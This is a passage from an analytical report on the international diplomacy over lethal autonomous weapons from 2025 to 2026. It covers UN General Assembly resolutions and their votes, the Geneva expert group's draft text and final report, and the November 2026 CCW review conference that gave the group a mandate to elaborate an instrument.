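The turnout in New York gives the membership argument some support, since two dozen or more outsiders came. Kiribati, a small Pacific state, spoke in three sessions. Still, about half of the UN's members stayed away, and the 96 states that came were only ten more than had attended the GGE's first session in 2017. Only about 40 states spoke individually, and 20 spoke in the five sessions in the table.

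The argument for a wider agenda was stronger. India had said that the GGE already covered the full range of concerns, but the group's chair, In den Bosch, told the meeting that initiatives outside the GGE raised topics it did not discuss, or not in great detail. He said its mandate was narrow because the matter was urgent and the group had few meeting days. The sessions on security and human rights support his account. But they produced mostly concerns and questions, and two days left little time to turn these into rules.

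Supporters of the Assembly also wanted to escape the consensus rule. Brazil complained that states in multilateral bodies were acting as if each had a veto, even over agendas. Egypt asked whether states were chasing a moving target with an outdated mandate, which it said was almost a decade old. The group had been meeting since 2017, but the mandate dates from 2023.

The May meeting took no decisions, so it could not test majority voting. The history of resolution 79/62 is better evidence of how majority voting works. No single state could block the resolution, but a few opponents kept a negotiating mandate out of it and, by Minor's account, limited the talks to two days. A majority can overrule such opponents only if it is willing to lose their support.

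Australia, speaking on behalf of 21 states, including France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, argued for Geneva as the forum. They warned that a process outside the GGE "would take us backwards rather than forwards" (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). They argued that the GGE had the necessary military, technical and legal expertise, and the best chance of reaching an outcome that every state could accept. They welcomed the New York meeting mainly as a way to inform other governments and recruit them to the CCW, which Singapore and Trinidad and Tobago had recently joined.

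This was not a statement against regulation. Bulgaria, one of the 21, had called for a new CCW protocol in its reply to the Secretary-General. Germany had co-sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, although it is not listed as a co-sponsor of the second. But other states that objected to a "parallel" track, such as Russia and the United States, had also opposed treaty negotiations in Geneva.

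The point about expertise is partly fair. None of the invited experts in the five sessions came from an army or a defence ministry, though delegations may have included military advisers. Drafting a treaty that sets operating limits requires people who know how armies use such systems. But for trafficking or policing, the UN's crime and human rights offices are more useful, and both sent speakers.

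The best argument for staying in Geneva is that the major military powers take part there. In den Bosch said he would rather take extra time to get "everybody on board" than accept a quick fix with little support from militarily significant states. The treaty banning nuclear weapons illustrates the danger, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The consultations also gave some support to his concern. According to Reaching Critical Will's list, the United States, China, India and Israel spoke after his briefing but in none of the five substantive sessions that followed. Russia spoke again, but only in the session on law.

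However, the states attending the Geneva talks have not reached agreement there either. Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using the consensus rule to block proposals for treaty negotiations. Minor accepts that an effective treaty needs states with military interests in these weapons, but argues that some of them want common rules and that the consensus rule prevents even those states from getting them. A treaty without the major powers would at least bind the states that joined it, which continued talks do not do.

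The May meeting gave little reason to fear that talks in New York would duplicate those in Geneva. Some of the legal and humanitarian debate repeated Geneva's, but much of the rest was new, and no one drafted a competing text. Austria called the meeting "an important bridge" to Geneva and hoped the GGE would fulfil its mandate. ICRC President Spoljaric urged states to seek negotiations in the UN, the CCW and other settings.

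A second set of negotiations would carry more risk, because governments could use progress in one forum as an excuse for delay in the other. Amnesty International urged the Assembly to set up treaty negotiations for 2026, and Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states* called for another meeting in New York and a resolution aimed at a treaty.

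## Later resolutions and the Geneva review conference of November 2026

The May consultations did not become a regular event. Austria and 30 co-sponsors brought a third draft to the First Committee in autumn 2025 but did not request another meeting in New York. The committee approved it on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/57.

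### Resolution 80/57 and the American vote

The resolution has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly calls for a comprehensive and inclusive approach and encourages states "to conduct further exchanges", but does not specify a place, date or organiser. In paragraph 2, it stresses the urgent need to address autonomous weapons within the CCW and to bring more states into the convention. In paragraph 3, it calls on the CCW parties to work towards completing the GGE's set of elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". In paragraph 4, it puts the subject on the agenda for 2026.

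In the introductory paragraphs, the Assembly also favours the Geneva process. It calls the rolling text, the GGE chair's evolving draft, "a significant milestone". It notes Guterres's calls for treaty negotiations but does not itself call for them, and it cites his remark in May that the work in the CCW is moving in the right direction. Stop Killer Robots called the result "a modest approach" that did not reflect most states' wish to start negotiations.

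The full Assembly adopted the text by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. Of the six eastern European countries that had abstained in 2024, only Poland did so again. India, which had opposed the first resolution and abstained on the second, neither opposed this one nor abstained.

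The American vote was the main change. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution and had neither opposed the 2024 one nor abstained on it. The reference to future negotiations may have contributed, since the American delegate had said in 2023 that it was not the right time to begin negotiating a treaty. But on the same day the United States also voted against two other resolutions on military AI. One arranged informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI in general, and the other demanded human control over nuclear command systems. This suggests that the new administration, in office since January, objected to UN work on military AI in general and not only to one phrase about autonomous weapons. Its legal position was more familiar. Reuters reported in March 2026, in an article carried by ThePrint, that the United States and Russia opposed new binding instruments because they considered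 existing law sufficient.

In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a fourth draft resolution in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than in the committee vote a year earlier and one fewer than in 2023, so the majority has hardly changed in size. The full Assembly had voted on each of the three earlier drafts in December, but no vote on the fourth had been reported by early December 2026.

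### The rolling text

The Assembly had asked the CCW parties to finish the GGE's elements, which tied its own next step to a draft that in den Bosch had first put forward in 2024. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was provisional, and nothing in it was agreed until everything was.

It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system counts even if a person has set the parameters of the target, for example by telling a drone which kind of vehicle to look for. It also counts if an army uses it only to injure people or damage objects. This was a compromise in the dispute between China and Austria over the word "lethal". The word stayed but excluded very little. States could still agree later to exclude certain types of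 system, so the old dispute over missile defences remained open.

The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibits using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, or when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. States would have to refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, apart from a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures.

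For all other autonomous weapons, the draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists measures by which states should ensure this:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks
- no significant changes by the system to its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use
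- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
- use only within a defined perimeter and against military objects

The draft also covers legal reviews, realistic testing, training, bias and the investigation of incidents. Under the draft, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets. This provision and the limit on machine learning partly address the concern Austria had raised in New York about weapons that change after a legal review.

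This is a two-tier approach, but most of the prohibitions in the upper tier repeat existing duties, since humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians and the use of indiscriminate weapons. The more practical limits are in the list, where the verb is "should". An army could therefore use a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, if it could do so lawfully.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for two further prohibitions, on systems that target people and on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The first would have matched Guterres's "moral line". Read literally, the measure on military objects would also keep autonomous weapons from targeting people, but it is only a recommendation.

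The United States objected from the other direction. *Human Responsibility Retained*, published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, reports that American delegations consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

Meanwhile, more states came to regard the draft as good enough to negotiate on. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces the increase. Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025, and by the end of that year 46 had declared their support. Another 26 followed at the GGE's March 2026 session, partly through a statement by the African parties to the CCW, and four more in the final session. Of these 76 states, 70 were among the CCW's 128 parties, which would have been enough to open negotiations if the CCW decided by majority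 vote.

The opponents had more influence over the drafting than you would expect from these numbers. In March, Russia spoke more often than any other country, and the United States was among the five most frequent speakers. By the morning of the GGE's last day, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken at least ten times in the final session.

Guterres and ICRC President Spoljaric made another joint appeal on 25 August, six days before that session began. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). They also considered the GGE's work "an ideal basis" for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research.

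### The GGE's final report

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group had agreed for the first time on a definition of the weapons it had been discussing since 2017. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) treated the definition as the main news and as "a first step" towards talks on a possible treaty.

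The definition is in paragraph 25, and in den Bosch explained its meaning for the record before the group adopted it. According to the UN's automatic transcript, he called it a "working characterization" that depends on what a system can do. The system's design purpose and primary function do not matter, and the group had considered proposals to include them but adopted none. A system that shoots down missiles is therefore not excluded just because it is defensive. Türkiye noted, however, that the definition leaves room for different understandings in future.

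In den Bosch also explained the limits of the definition. A system can fall outside it if the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves chosen a specific group of targets, such as a military formation they have identified. If they have chosen only a category of target, and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system falls within the definition. A missile sent against one known column of tanks would be outside the definition, and a drone sent to find and destroy any tanks in an area would be inside it.

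Delegations had argued over what else humans must decide. In a UN transcript, one delegation objects to adding "the moment of engagement" to the exclusion, arguing that the critical judgement is the choice of target, not the timing of the strike. The difference would matter for a weapon that circles over a radar station that a person has assigned to it and strikes when the radar switches on, because no person decides when it strikes.

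Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations that removed much of the report's legal weight. Its delegate said the elements created no new obligations and that every "must" in them referred only to duties a state already had. The delegate added that references to control and human judgement set no new standard and did not require constant human control. Türkiye also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty, although 76 states wanted to use the text that way.

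The phrase about control seems to have changed as well. The December draft had "human judgement and control", but both Türkiye and in den Bosch spoke of "control and human judgment" when describing the final text. In the new order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". This may have been a concession to the United States or to others that disliked the earlier wording.

Austria was unhappy with the last week of talks. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting for the review conference a week later that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The 76 states had endorsed versions of the text from before these changes, so their support does not automatically extend to the final one. Austria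 still considered the result "a solid basis" and wanted the conference to turn it into a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". The report left the hardest question to the review conference. It recommended that the parties consider and endorse the elements, without prejudging the nature of any instrument, and decide by consensus how the group would continue.

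### What states wanted from the review conference

At the preparatory meeting, Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee that would handle autonomous weapons at the conference, invited states to set out their views. Austria argued that "another deliberative mandate" would not settle anything. Russia wanted such a mandate. Its delegate welcomed the report and hoped the conference would endorse it, but said the GGE "should remain a forum for discussions". Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. China asked for a mandate acceptable to all.

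European governments took different positions. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that built on the report and kept the consensus behind it, but did not call for a mandate to negotiate. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing that the conference launch negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes their aim as a rulebook to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

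The United States opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to the Swiss press report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Israel also opposed binding rules. Around 100 countries supported them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Automated Decision Research's higher count of 130 covers all countries that have expressed general support for a treaty, including some outside the CCW.

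### The week in Geneva

The conference opened on Monday 16 November under a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni. Guterres told the delegates in a video message that "even war has limits" and urged them to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, diplomats told Reuters. On the last night, negotiators spent hours on a few words, including "negotiate". Some countries rejected that word, and the parties settled on "elaborate" instead, Thöni said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

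The parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, in Thöni's words. The GGE is to do this work by consensus and recommend the instrument's legal form. It will meet in March 2027 and again in August and September.

The group now has to write the instrument itself, whereas the 2023 mandate required it only to formulate elements of one. Switzerland's foreign ministry, in the press release quoted by Ziegler, described this as a mandate "to begin drafting". Thöni told AFP that the process should establish which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which ones states can regulate instead. This is again the two-tier approach. He presented the agreement as evidence that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results" in a divided world.

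Campaign groups judged the outcome against what most states had asked for. Stop Killer Robots called it "a watered-down mandate" without a clear path to a treaty, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing" and said the technology was "racing ahead". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of the advocacy group Lex International, told the Associated Press that the parties were "pushing the can down the road". Before the conference, the ICRC had called for binding rules, but the parties did not commit to any. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

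The diplomat's verdict seems about right. Russia had wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion and instead accepted a drafting task with an end date, so Deen's headline is too strong in calling the result a dead end. But the opponents gave up little, because the consensus rule allows any of them to reject a binding form in 2028 or hold up the drafting before then. The new word also lets both sides describe the coming talks as they like.

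The decision also meant that states had missed Guterres's target of a treaty by 2026. The Associated Press describes the deadline more loosely, as one for launching negotiations, but the parties missed that too. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026.

### Nakamitsu at the close

Nakamitsu's office had supported the talks throughout, and both in den Bosch and Türkiye thanked it when the GGE finished its work. Speaking to the press, she called the outcome of the review conference a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as "half full or half empty", since Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement that year, according to ABC News. She added that a binding instrument was still possible.

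She was right, because the mandate does not rule out a treaty or a declaration. Her assessment was close to Thöni's and much gentler than the campaigners', which is unsurprising because her office will have to help the same states with the next two years of talks.

Her comments were also more cautious than in June 2025, when she said she saw "an emerging agreement" that states should prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The GGE's work since then has not shown such agreement. The December 2025 draft prohibited only weapons and uses that violate humanitarian law, and left armies free to use other weapons that choose their own targets. Russia and Türkiye accepted the group's final report but still rejected new binding rules.
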